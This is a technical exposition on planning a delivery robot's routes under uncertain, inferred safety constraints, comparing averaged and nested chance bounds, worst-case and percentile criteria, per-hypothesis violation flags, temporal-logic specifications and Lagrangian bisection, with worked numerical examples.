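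$$V(\pi) = \sum_\tau p(\tau) \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\, \mathbf{1}[\tau, \theta] = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, q(\tau).$$

As a check, put a wet patch at the start of route L, from which the robot slips into the stairwell with probability 0.03. Under H2 a violation is certain, because the robot either falls or drives on into cell a. Under the other four hypotheses it breaks the constraint only if it slips. The average over hypotheses is

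$$V = 0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.03 = 0.0688.$$

A run includes a fall with probability 0.03, in which case it certainly breaks the constraint. A run without a fall has probability 0.97 and breaks the constraint with probability 0.04. The probability of a violation, averaged over trajectories, is again $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.04 = 0.0688$. Each risk alone is below the limit of 0.05, but together they exceed it. The route would meet the limit only if the slip probability were about 0.01 or less.

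### When the run gives evidence about the constraint

The average over trajectories requires that the dynamics do not depend on $\theta$ and that the robot observes nothing about $\theta$ during the run. If the robot can observe evidence about the constraint, its policy can react to it, and the probability of a trajectory then differs between hypotheses.

Suppose a lamp at the entrance to L shows red if the area with a, b and c is closed and green if it is open. The robot takes L on green and S on red. Under H2 it takes S and falls with probability 0.04, and under the other hypotheses it takes L and violates no constraint, so $V = 0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$. A planner that averages over trajectories with the old $q(L) = 0.04$ gets $0.96 \times 0.04 + 0.0016 = 0.04$, which is 25 times too high, because it counts a risk on L that is zero when the lamp is green.

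The formula becomes correct again if the violation probability of each trajectory takes the evidence from that trajectory into account:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\tau \bar p(\tau)\, \Pr\big(\tau \text{ enters } U(\theta) \mid D, \tau\big), \qquad \bar p(\tau) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\, p(\tau \mid \pi, \theta).$$

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies this kind of problem in general. The agent sees the current state but doesn't know which of a finite list of environments it is in, and the environment stays the same throughout the run. After each step, the agent multiplies the probability of each environment by the probability of the observed step in that environment, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the paper's example, a player draws from a deck in which either card 1 or card 2 has a duplicate. If the player starts with a probability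 of 3/4 that card 2 has the duplicate, drawing card 2 raises that probability to 6/7, and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5.

### When the dynamics are uncertain as well

The slip probability on S is also an estimate. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) make this point about wind loads on buildings in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind is random, but engineers model it from historical data, so their model of the randomness improves as they gather more.

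Let $\varphi$ stand for the unknown parameters of the dynamics, such as how slippery the floor is. A hypothesis is then a pair $(\theta, \varphi)$, and

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\theta, \varphi} p(\theta, \varphi \mid D)\, p(\pi, \theta, \varphi).$$

The average over trajectories remains valid if $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are independent given the data and the run still reveals nothing about $\theta$. The planner only has to average $p(\tau)$ over $\varphi$ first. The average over trajectories fails if $\theta$ and $\varphi$ depend on each other. For example, the area on L might be closed because its floor is wet, and then a skid on the way in is evidence that the robot shouldn't be there.

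Doubt about the dynamics can matter even when it leaves $V(\pi)$ unchanged. Suppose the slip probability on S is 0.02 with probability 3/4 and 0.10 with probability 1/4. The average is 0.04, as before, so S still meets a limit of 0.05 on $V$. But there is now a 25% chance that the robot will fall on one run in ten.

### The same route a hundred times

If the robot drives L a hundred times, it breaks the constraint either on every run or on none, since the closed-off area is the same each time. On S, each run is a new chance to slip. If the policy doesn't change between runs and slips on different runs are independent, the probability of at least one violation in $n$ runs is

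$$V_n(\pi) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid D)\,\big[1 - (1 - p(\pi,\theta))^n\big].$$

| | Route L | Route S | Route L with the wet patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability on one run | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0688 |
| Expected number of violating runs in 100 | 4 | 4 | 6.9 |
| Probability of at least one violation in 100 runs | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Probability that all 100 runs violate | 0.04 | practically 0 | 0.04 |

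For a given $V$, the chance of at least one violation lies between $V$ and $1 - (1 - V)^n$. It equals $V$ when every $p(\pi,\theta)$ is 0 or 1, as on L, and $1 - (1 - V)^n$ when $p(\pi,\theta)$ is the same under every hypothesis, as on S.

A designer who cares about a whole deployment can treat the hundred runs as one long run and set the limit on $V_{100}$. If the limit is 0.05, L still passes and S far exceeds it. A route whose only risk is slipping would need a slip probability of at most about 0.0005 per run to pass.

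Feedback widens the gap. If somebody reports the first violation on L, the robot learns that H2 is true, so route R is clear. It can then switch to R, and the expected number of violating runs drops from 4 to 0.04. A fall on S has no such benefit, because the robot already knew it might slip there.

The advantage of L depends on all the runs sharing one constraint. If a company sends robots to a hundred buildings, each with its own independent 0.04 chance of a closed-off area on the route, the probability that at least one robot breaks a constraint is again 0.98. Any robot whose route crosses a closed-off area breaks the constraint on every run until someone stops it.

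### A limit on the average or a limit for most hypotheses

A limit on $V(\pi)$ is an *averaged bound*. Under it, a low violation probability on one hypothesis can offset a high one on another. A *nested bound* keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart. It has two levels, $\varepsilon$ for the dynamics and $\beta$ for the constraint, and requires

$$\Pr_\theta\big(p(\pi,\theta) > \varepsilon\big) \le \beta.$$

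With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the designer wants to be 95% sure that the policy breaks the constraint on at most one run in ten.

Each bound implies a version of the other. Suppose the nested bound holds, and let $b \le \beta$ be the posterior probability of the hypotheses with $p(\pi,\theta) > \varepsilon$. Under those hypotheses the violation probability is at most 1, and under the rest it is at most $\varepsilon$. So

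$$V(\pi) \le b + (1-b)\,\varepsilon \le \beta + (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon,$$

where the last step holds because the middle expression grows with $b$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the limit is 0.145. A policy reaches it if it certainly fails under 5% of the posterior and fails one time in ten under the rest. So "95% sure of at most 10%" doesn't mean that the overall risk is at most 10%.

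Now suppose instead that $V(\pi) \le \delta$, and let $m$ be the posterior probability of the hypotheses with $p(\pi,\theta) > \varepsilon$. These hypotheses alone contribute at least $\varepsilon m$ to the average, so $\varepsilon m \le V(\pi) \le \delta$ and

$$\Pr_\theta\big(p(\pi,\theta) > \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

By Markov's inequality, the designer can guarantee the nested bound with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ by setting $\delta = 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, a tenth of the delivery robot's risk level. No larger $\delta$ guarantees it in general, because a policy that fails slightly more than one time in ten under slightly more than 5% of the posterior, and never otherwise, has a $V$ just above 0.005 but breaks the nested bound.

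But requiring $V \le 0.005$ to guarantee the nested bound is stricter than necessary here, because L and S both satisfy that bound with $V = 0.04$.

| Requirement | L | S | R | L with the wet patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V \le 0.05$ | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| $V \le 0.005$ | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Nested, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
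| Nested, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.03$ | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Nested, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.05$ | passes | fails | fails | fails |

At a risk level of 0.05 for a single run, L and S are safe enough and R is not. Unlike a limit on $V$ for one run, the nested bound can separate L from S, because lowering $\beta$ rules out L and lowering $\varepsilon$ rules out S.

### Arguments for each bound

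The averaged bound is easiest to justify for a single run. If a violation does the same harm whatever caused it, two policies with the same $V$ are equally risky, however much of the risk comes from slipping. A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) report on risk assessment describes a similar view, sometimes held by analysts, that ambiguity about how to classify an uncertainty is unimportant if it doesn't affect the conclusions that matter for the decision.

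The averaged bound also doesn't depend on how the modeller divides uncertainty between chance and unknown facts. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not, so the label can change with the model. Suppose the robot slips on S exactly when a cleaner has mopped that morning, which happens on 4% of days. A modeller who doesn't know about the cleaner treats the slip as chance, so $p(\pi,\theta) = 0.04$ under every hypothesis. A modeller who knows about the cleaner treats the mopping as an unknown fact about today, so $p(\pi,\theta)$ is 1 under hypotheses with 4% of the posterior probability and 0 under the rest. $V$ is 0.04 in both models. The nested bound with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.05$ rejects S in the first model and accepts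 it in the second, although the floor is the same.

People can also misread a nested bound. According to the University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, separating the two kinds of uncertainty may lead to misinterpretation, particularly of the confidence bounds on the estimated probabilities.

One argument for the nested bound is that its inner level is a frequency someone could measure. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* explains that if a model's inputs capture only random variation, its reliability figure describes the proportion of systems that will meet the requirement in the long run. The 0.04 on S is such a proportion, since about 4% of runs will end in a fall. No series of trips along L will show 4% violations. The book adds that separating random variation from epistemic uncertainty lets an analyst explore whether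 more information could reduce the epistemic part. This is useful for the delivery robot because asking the building manager one question could settle the whole risk on L, while more information would not make S less slippery.

In *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics*, Hickey and Langley (2023) report a more philosophical argument that engineers should keep separate descriptions of random variation and of doubt about a fixed fact, because the first is naturally a matter of frequencies and the second is subjective. They say engineers commonly don't do this in practice.

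The case for the nested bound seems much weaker once the designer applies the averaged bound to the whole deployment, because $V_{100}$ already differs between L and S. The nested bound still fits better when the requirement is itself a frequency, such as at most one violation in a thousand trips, or when the designer must decide whether to collect more data.

Both bounds assume that the posterior can be trusted. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) give the example of a car whose mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. Without information about which values are more likely, they see no logical justification for using probabilities to reason about the car's behaviour. With a prior, a Bayesian treatment is possible. For an inferred constraint, this worry applies most to cells that no demonstrator had a reason to enter.

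### Hypotheses that both bounds write off

Route L satisfies the averaged bound at $\delta = 0.05$ and the nested bound at $\beta = 0.05$, but if H2 is true, the robot drives through the closed-off area on every run. Both bounds allow a policy that is certain to violate a hypothesized constraint, as long as the probability of that hypothesis is below the tolerance.

The averaged bound gives each hypothesis protection in proportion to its probability. Since $p(\theta \mid D)\, p(\pi,\theta) \le V(\pi)$, a limit of $\delta$ implies

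$$p(\pi,\theta) \le \frac{\delta}{p(\theta \mid D)}.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, the robot can violate H1, which has probability 0.84, on at most 6% of runs. It can violate a hypothesis with probability 0.10 on up to half of its runs, and one with probability 0.04 on all of them.

This is more troubling than writing off hypotheses at random, because the planner optimises reward and so gives up the constraints that would reduce reward most if obeyed. These often block the convenient route. The bound also ignores how bad each violation would be. If H2 is a ward with infectious patients and H3 is a freshly waxed floor, a violation counts the same under both. A designer who can quantify the harm can limit expected harm instead, so that an unlikely but terrible violation uses up more of the allowance.

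Lowering the tolerance rules out L, but the same problem remains for less likely hypotheses. Bordais and Raskin give a condition for a finite list of hypotheses. If $d$ is the smallest prior probability of any environment and the average failure probability is at most $d\varepsilon$, then the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment. With $d = 0.04$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the delivery robot would need $V \le 0.004$. With infinitely many hypotheses, such as when an obstacle's edges could lie anywhere in a range, $d$ is zero and the condition requires $V = 0$.

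They also prove that the best worst-case performance equals the best average performance under the least favourable prior. For the delivery robot, S has a violation probability of 0.04 under every prior, so the lowest achievable $V$ is never above 0.04. The posterior in the robot's table reaches this maximum, since it gives L, R and S violation probabilities of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.04.

Averaging over tasks instead of constraints has the same weakness. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) limits the probability that a robot with unknown dynamics fails its task. That probability is an average over planning problems from some distribution, so a robot could satisfy the limit and still fail every time on a rare kind of problem.

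One reply to the objection is to have the agent obey the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible given the data, instead of averaging over all of them.

### Guarantees for every model in a set

In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) assign no probability distribution to the unknown parameter. Their example is a drone that flies in random wind and has an unknown mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. They look for a controller that, for every mass in that range, reaches the goal safely with at least a stated probability.

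The method divides the drone's positions and speeds into regions, which become the states of a finite model. For each action it draws samples of the noise. Since the mass is unknown, each sample leads to a set of possible next positions. The share of samples whose whole set lies inside a region gives a low estimate of the probability of moving there, and the share whose set touches the region gives a high one. Adding a margin for sampling error gives an interval for each transition probability. The method then chooses the policy that maximises the probability of success under the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. For example, suppose an action leads to one state with a probability in $[0.5, 0.8]$ and to the only other state with a probability in $[0.2, 0.4]$. The worst case for reaching the first state is 0.6, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and the second is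 at most 0.4.

The margin has to cover all the intervals at once, but the number of samples this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of intervals. The drone model had 480 regions and 20,000 noise samples. If there were also 480 actions, an overall confidence of 95% would add only about 0.02 to the upper end of each interval.

The stated confidence accounts for the chance that the noise samples are unrepresentative. It isn't a probability about the drone's mass. If the samples are representative, the guarantee holds for every mass in the set, including 0.75 kg and 1 kg.

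Badings and colleagues isolated the effect of the mass by making the noise almost zero, then compared their method with a version that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. At the edges of the mass range, 6% of that version's controllers fell short of their guaranteed success probability. None of the full method's controllers did, even for masses well outside the range.

The guarantee depends on which models the designer puts in the set. If the set contains all five hypotheses about the delivery robot's floor, the worst-case violation probability is 1 on L and R and 0.04 on S, so the robot takes S. If the designer leaves out H2, the worst case on L falls to 0. A worst-case limit of $\varepsilon$ over a set with posterior probability $1 - \beta$ implies the nested bound. Conversely, such a set exists for every policy that meets the nested bound, but the planner may be unable to identify the set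 until it has found the policy.

A worst case can also be too pessimistic. In their 2023 paper, Badings and colleagues distinguish between a model that stays fixed from the start and one that an adversary can change at every step. Efficient methods usually assume that the uncertainty at one state is independent of the uncertainty at the others (*rectangularity*). Suppose a route passes two corners, and exactly one is wet, with a slip probability of 0.04. The true risk is 0.04 whichever corner is wet. An adversary that picks the worst case at each corner separately makes both wet, and the risk rises to 0.078. Treating the corners separately loses the information that only one is wet, just as a map of per-cell probabilities loses the information that distinguishes L from R. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

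### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proposed a criterion that has the same structure as the nested bound but applies to reward. In the form that Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use, the planner looks for the policy $\pi$ and the largest number $y$ such that

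$$\Pr_{P}\big(\rho(\pi, P) \ge y\big) \ge 1 - \beta.$$

Here $P$ is a set of transition probabilities drawn from the posterior, and $\rho(\pi, P)$ is the policy's expected return under $P$. The expectation averages over the random dynamics, and the outer probability accounts for uncertainty about $P$.

To apply this to safety, let a run score $-1$ if it breaks the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The expected return is then $-p(\pi,\theta)$, and the criterion finds the policy with the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the nested bound holds at the chosen $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ is 0 for L, 0.04 for S and 1 for R, so L counts as perfectly safe. At $\beta = 0.03$, it rises to 1 for L, and S becomes the best route. The route that a percentile criterion prefers can thus change when $\beta$ crosses the probability of a single hypothesis, whereas $V$ changes smoothly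 as that probability changes.

Delage and Mannor found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the general problem is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain, but if the uncertain rewards have a Gaussian prior, the problem becomes a type of convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently.

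The usual workaround is to build a set that contains the true model with high probability and plan for the worst model in it. Lobo and colleagues show how cautious this can be. In their example, an action has three possible outcomes, two worth 0.25 and one worth $-1$, and the posterior mean for the probability of the bad outcome is about 0.05. Their set with 80% posterior probability contains a model in which the bad outcome has probability 0.18, and planning for that model gives a return of 0.025. The posterior probability that the bad outcome is that likely is only about 2%. By their calculation, the action's return is at least 0.17 with 80% probability. The set is too large because it limits errors in every direction, when only errors that make the bad outcome more likely matter.

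At each state, their own method estimates the relevant percentile of each action's value directly from posterior samples, without constructing the set, and picks the action with the highest percentile. This gives a tighter lower bound on the percentile criterion than the usual sets do.

### Which measures allow planning step by step

Planners for ordinary Markov decision processes rely on *dynamic programming*, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can come next. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, studied which risk measures still allow this when the model is uncertain. A risk measure here is a rule that turns the distribution of a policy's expected return over possible models into one number, such as the average, a percentile or the worst case.

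Among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never rank a policy lower for doing better under every model, dynamic programming works only for the worst case and the best case when the model is unknown but fixed. If the model changes at random at every step, dynamic programming also works for the average, but it doesn't work for percentiles in either setting.

One of their examples shows why the average fails. A process starts in a state where it earns 1 at every step. At each step it stays there with an unknown probability $X$, and otherwise ends. $X$ could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and each step counts half as much as the one before. The average value is $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.386$. Dynamic programming would require this number to equal the first reward plus half the average of $X$ times the same number, but

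$$1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 1.386 \approx 1.347.$$

The discrepancy arises because a process that has stayed for several steps probably has a high $X$, while the recursion keeps using the original average of one half.

The general proof starts from a small problem in which dynamic programming forces the risk measure to scale in proportion to the rewards and to add up over independent quantities. By a known theorem, only mixtures of the worst case, the average and the best case have both properties. A further condition rules out the mixtures, and the example above rules out the average for a fixed model.

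The theorem concerns uncertain transition probabilities with known rewards. An uncertain constraint fits this setting if entering a forbidden cell sends the robot to a "violated" state, because $\theta$ then determines which cells lead there. The averaged bound limits the average of $V$, and the nested bound limits a percentile of $V$. With a fixed constraint, neither bound allows a general recursion over cells alone.

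If the robot ran such a recursion anyway, it would in effect redraw the hypothesis at every step. On route L, this would treat the cells as independent and give a violation probability of $1 - 0.96^3 \approx 0.115$ instead of 0.04.

Benyamine and colleagues point out that their result rules out one kind of algorithm but doesn't make the problem unsolvable. A planner can optimise the policy directly, for example by gradient descent, though the best policy may need to depend on the history. Adding information to the state may also restore the recursion. For example, the state could include a record of which hypotheses have been violated, which the planner needs to count only the first violation.

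## Computing policies when the dynamics are random

A planner can again plan step by step under the averaged bound if it adds to the state a record of the hypotheses the run has already violated. The limit on $V(\pi)$ then becomes a limit on an expected total, which standard methods can handle. But the record enlarges the state space, and the optimal policies can behave in ways a designer may not want.

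### Why the robot's cell is not enough

Suppose the route to the goal has two halves that meet at a junction. The floor on the first half is so slick that the robot crosses cell a or cell d with probability one half each, whatever it does. From the junction, it can take a short corridor through cell b or a longer one with no doubtful cells.

If the robot came through a, crossing b adds no risk, because H2 forbids both cells. If it came through d, crossing b raises the probability of a violation from 0.04 (from H3) to 0.08, because H2 adds another 0.04. A robot that always takes the short corridor has $V = 0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.06$, which is over the limit of 0.05. A robot that takes it only after crossing a has $V = 0.04$ and uses the short corridor on half of its runs. A policy that chooses actions from the current cell alone can't do this, because the robot is at the same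 junction in both cases. Tossing a coin at the junction would also use the short corridor half the time, but it would raise $V$ to 0.05.

The difficulty exists even when the constraint is known. Schmid and colleagues show that ordinary dynamic programming fails when the limit applies to the whole run, because whether a run counts as safe depends on every state in it. To fix this, they add the same kind of yes-or-no variable to the state as Cordiano and colleagues do.

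### One flag for each hypothesis

With an uncertain constraint, the planner needs one such variable for each hypothesis. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ be the hypotheses and $w_k = p(\theta_k \mid D)$ their posterior probabilities. The flag $z_k$ is 0 until the run enters $U(\theta_k)$ and 1 from then on:

$$z_{k,t} = \max\big(z_{k,t-1},\ \mathbf{1}[s_t \in U(\theta_k)]\big), \qquad z_{k,-1} = 0.$$

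A raised flag means that the robot has broken the constraint if $\theta_k$ is true, not that it has broken the true constraint. The robot can therefore work out all the flags from its own movements, without a sensor that detects violations. The next flags depend only on the current flags and the next cell, so $(s_t, z_t)$ is a Markov state.

Whenever a flag rises, the planner charges the posterior probability of its hypothesis:

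$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(z_{k,t} - z_{k,t-1}).$$

The expected total charge equals $V(\pi)$. Over a run, the differences for each flag add up to its final value $z_{k,T}$, which is 1 if the run entered $U(\theta_k)$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore the conditional violation probability $p(\pi, \theta_k)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] = \sum_{k} w_k\,\mathbb{E}[z_{k,T}] = \sum_k w_k\, p(\pi,\theta_k) = V(\pi).$$

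Expectations add even when the flags are dependent, so the proof does not assume that the uncertainties about different cells are independent. When a single hypothesis has probability 1, the charge is the first-violation count that Cordiano and colleagues use. The problem is now an ordinary constrained Markov decision process on the pairs $(s, z)$, where the planner maximises reward while keeping the expected total charge at or below $\delta$.

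Here is a run that crosses a, d and b and then ends with a fall into the stairwell.

| The robot enters | Flags that rise | Charge | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | H2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| d | H3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| b | none | 0 | 0.08 |
| the stairwell | H1, H4 and H5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Every run that certainly breaks the constraint has a total of 1, whatever happened earlier in the run. On route L with the wet patch, the robot slips with probability 0.03, which makes the total 1. Otherwise the total is 0.04, with 0.04 added at a and nothing at b or c. The expected total is $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.04 = 0.0688$, which matches the direct calculation.

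Like the average over trajectories, the construction works only if the dynamics are the same under every hypothesis and the run reveals nothing about which hypothesis is true. If the robot can see a lamp at the entrance to L that gives evidence about the true hypothesis, the planner has to track the changing posterior as well as the flags.

Planners for tasks with no fixed end usually discount later rewards, but discounting the penalty for violations would make late violations count for little. If only the rewards are discounted, the best action could depend on the time as well as on the state. Cordiano and colleagues solve this by storing the current discount factor $\gamma^t$ as an extra state variable and multiplying only the performance term by it, so that both totals are plain sums.

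### The number of flag patterns

With $K$ hypotheses there are up to $2^K$ flag patterns, and the planner may need to store a value for every combination of cell and pattern. The maximum number of patterns is 32 for five hypotheses, about a million for 20, and about $10^{30}$ if the planner treats 100 posterior samples as separate hypotheses.

But many patterns can never occur. Only the stairwell raises the flag for H1, and it raises all five flags, so a delivery robot that moves freely can produce only 17 patterns. If it keeps to the three routes, it can produce only six. When the unsafe sets are nested, as with an obstacle whose top edge is unknown, entering one means entering all the larger ones, so $K$ hypotheses give only $K + 1$ patterns.

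Checking a policy takes much less computation than finding the best one. If the policy depends only on the cell and the step, a planner can compute each $p(\pi, \theta_k)$ separately with a single flag, which takes $K$ small calculations. The joint pattern of flags matters for optimisation because the best action at the junction depends on which flags are up.

A planner can also use fewer flags by omitting unlikely hypotheses with a total probability of $\beta$ and assuming that the policy violates all of them. Limiting the expected charge for the remaining hypotheses to $\delta - \beta$ then ensures that $V(\pi) \le \delta$. The policy may be too cautious, because it may actually satisfy some of the omitted hypotheses.

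### Rules about order and completion

Safety rules don't always take the form of forbidden states. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, work with hypotheses such as "place the plate before the bowl". They write each one as a formula in *linear temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". In this logic, H2 becomes "the robot is always outside a, b, c and the stairwell". They represent the robot's uncertainty as a probability distribution over a finite list of formulas.

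For each formula, they build an *automaton*, a small machine whose state records what the robot still has to do or avoid. Suppose one formula requires visiting W1 before W2 and never visiting T0, while another only requires visiting W2 and never visiting T0. A robot that goes straight to W2 has permanently failed the first formula, but under the second it only has to keep avoiding T0. The automata for these two formulas have four and three states, which makes 12 combinations, but only five can occur. A flag is the simplest such automaton, with two states.

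Shah and colleagues then combine the automata with the model of the robot's surroundings to get an ordinary Markov decision process. In the worst case, the combined automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas, for the same reason that flag patterns do. They also use a shortcut that should work for flags. Because the automaton's transitions are known, a learning robot that observes the result of one action can update its estimates for every automaton state at once. In their tests, a robot that did this learned faster and more consistently than one that didn't.

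A distribution over formulas, unlike a single formula, can be satisfied in several ways, and Shah and colleagues define four criteria. In each, a formula contributes $+1$ to the final reward if the run satisfies it and $-1$ if not.

| Criterion | Formulas that count | Weight of each formula |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | only the most probable | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | all | equal |
| Minimum regret | all | its probability |
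| Chance constrained | the likeliest, until their total probability reaches $1 - \delta$ | its probability |

Under the minimum-regret criterion, a run that fails formulas with a total probability of $q$ earns $(1 - q) - q = 1 - 2q$, so the expected reward is $1 - 2V(\pi)$, where $V(\pi)$ is the joint violation probability. Maximising this reward gives the policy with the lowest possible $V$ and ignores the length and cost of the run.

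One synthetic experiment has a start position and four corners, T0, W0, W1 and W2. Each formula requires the agent to avoid T0 and visit one of the other corners. The formulas for W0, W1 and W2 have probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Under the most-likely criterion, the agent always visits W0 and may skip W1 and W2. Under maximum coverage or minimum regret, it visits all three. Under the chance-constrained criterion with $\delta = 0.3$, the planner drops the formula for W1, and the agent always visits W0 and W2. The probability of a violation is at most 0.25, within the intended limit of 0.3.

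### Why the "chance constrained" criterion gives no bound

That result depends on the remaining formulas being compatible. In another synthetic case, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the agent from visiting W2, and a third with probability 0.8 requires it. Maximum coverage satisfies the two unlikely formulas because they outnumber the third, so $V = 0.8$. Minimum regret satisfies the third, so $V = 0.2$, the lowest possible value.

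Applied to these formulas with $\delta = 0.1$, the chance-constrained criterion requires the planner to keep those with probabilities 0.8 and 0.15, since the most likely one alone doesn't reach 0.9. No run satisfies both, so the best reward is $0.8 - 0.15 = 0.65$, which the agent earns by visiting W2. The violation probability is then 0.2, twice the limit, but the reward doesn't show this. A true chance constraint would have no solution here, and the planner would have to report that.

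The criterion guarantees $V \le \delta$ if the policy is certain to satisfy all the formulas it keeps. If the policy has probability $\eta$ of failing at least one of them, because the formulas conflict or an action goes wrong, the guarantee weakens to $V \le \delta + \eta$.

The choice of formulas is also cruder than a chance constraint requires. For the delivery robot at $\delta = 0.05$, the criterion keeps H1 and any three of the other four hypotheses, which each have probability 0.04. If the planner drops H2, the best route is L, with an expected reward of 0.96. If it drops H3, L earns 0.88 and S earns 0.883, so the robot takes S. A planner with a true chance constraint could drop whichever hypotheses allow the highest expected reward, as long as $V$ stays within the limit.

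Shah and colleagues recommend the criterion mainly because it saves computation when a few formulas hold most of the probability, and their dinner-table experiment shows how much. A robot arm had to place eight objects, three of them in a fixed order because they are stacked. The posterior, inferred from 30 demonstrations, covered 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. In the simulation, each action had an 80% chance of success.

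| Criterion | Formulas kept | Automaton states | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

Planning for the most probable formula failed on half of the runs because that formula lacks one of the true ordering rules. Keeping three or four formulas nearly eliminated the violations and cut the automaton to less than a sixth of its full size. The experiment doesn't test the risk level, though, because it used only one true formula and one posterior. At $\delta = 0.3$ the planner dropped even the true formula, and it presumably did well because the three formulas it kept together contained the same ordering rules.

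The minimum-regret policy used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) describe this as a general weakness of trying to satisfy many candidate formulas at once, which can restrict the robot more than the task requires. Their robot instead performs the run whose acceptability is most uncertain under its current beliefs and asks the teacher whether it was acceptable. When people in a study taught a robot to set a table this way, the learned distribution's similarity to the intended rule averaged 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

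### Solving the problem with a price on risk

To solve the constrained problem with flags, a planner can put a price $\lambda$ on the violation probability and minimise the expected cost plus $\lambda V(\pi)$. Here $\ell(s,a)$ is the cost of a step, such as one unit per move. For a fixed $\lambda$, dynamic programming works on the enlarged state:

$$J_t(s,z) = \min_a \Big\{ \ell(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\lambda \sum_k w_k (z'_k - z_k) + J_{t+1}(s', z')\Big] \Big\},$$

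where $z'$ are the flags after the robot enters $s'$. In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues give this method for a single known constraint and prove that raising $\lambda$ never makes the optimal policy less safe. The planner can therefore find the right price by bisection, halving the range of possible values at each step.

Suppose routes L and S are closed. Route R takes 8 moves with a violation probability of 0.12, and a path around the outside of the building takes 20 moves with no risk. The search for $\lambda$ starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of $(20 - 8)/0.05 = 240$, from a formula in the 2023 paper. At $\lambda = 120$, R has a penalized length of $8 + 120 \times 0.12 = 22.4$, so the planner chooses the outside path. At $\lambda = 60$, R's penalized length is 15.2 and the planner chooses R. The search converges to $\lambda = 100$, where both paths have a penalized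 length of 20.

At that penalty, neither route alone is the best answer. R exceeds the 0.05 limit, and the outside path uses none of the allowed risk. The planner does better to pick a route at random before the run, with probability $5/12$ for R and $7/12$ for the outside path. The violation probability is then $\tfrac{5}{12} \times 0.12 = 0.05$, which meets the limit, and the average trip takes 15 moves instead of the outside path's 20.

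Schmid and colleagues prove that the optimum for a known constraint is always such a mixture of at most two deterministic policies. Each policy has an expected cost and a probability of safety, which together define a point in a plane. Choosing randomly between policies fills in the area spanned by these points, and a planner can reach any point in that area by mixing two of them. The argument requires only that both quantities are averages over runs, so it also applies to $V(\pi)$. After 20 bisection steps from a range of 240, their bound guarantees that the mixture's expected cost is within 0.0001 moves of the best possible.

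If L is open and takes 10 moves, the planner instead mixes R with L, using R on one run in eight. This lowers the average only from 10 moves to 9.75.

A single policy is enough, without a random choice between policies, if the lowest achievable cost rises along a strictly convex curve as the required safety increases. Cordiano and colleagues prove that their algorithm for infinite-horizon tasks converges to one deterministic policy that is optimal and meets the limit. But on a floor with only a few fixed routes, no deterministic policy does as well as a random mixture of policies.

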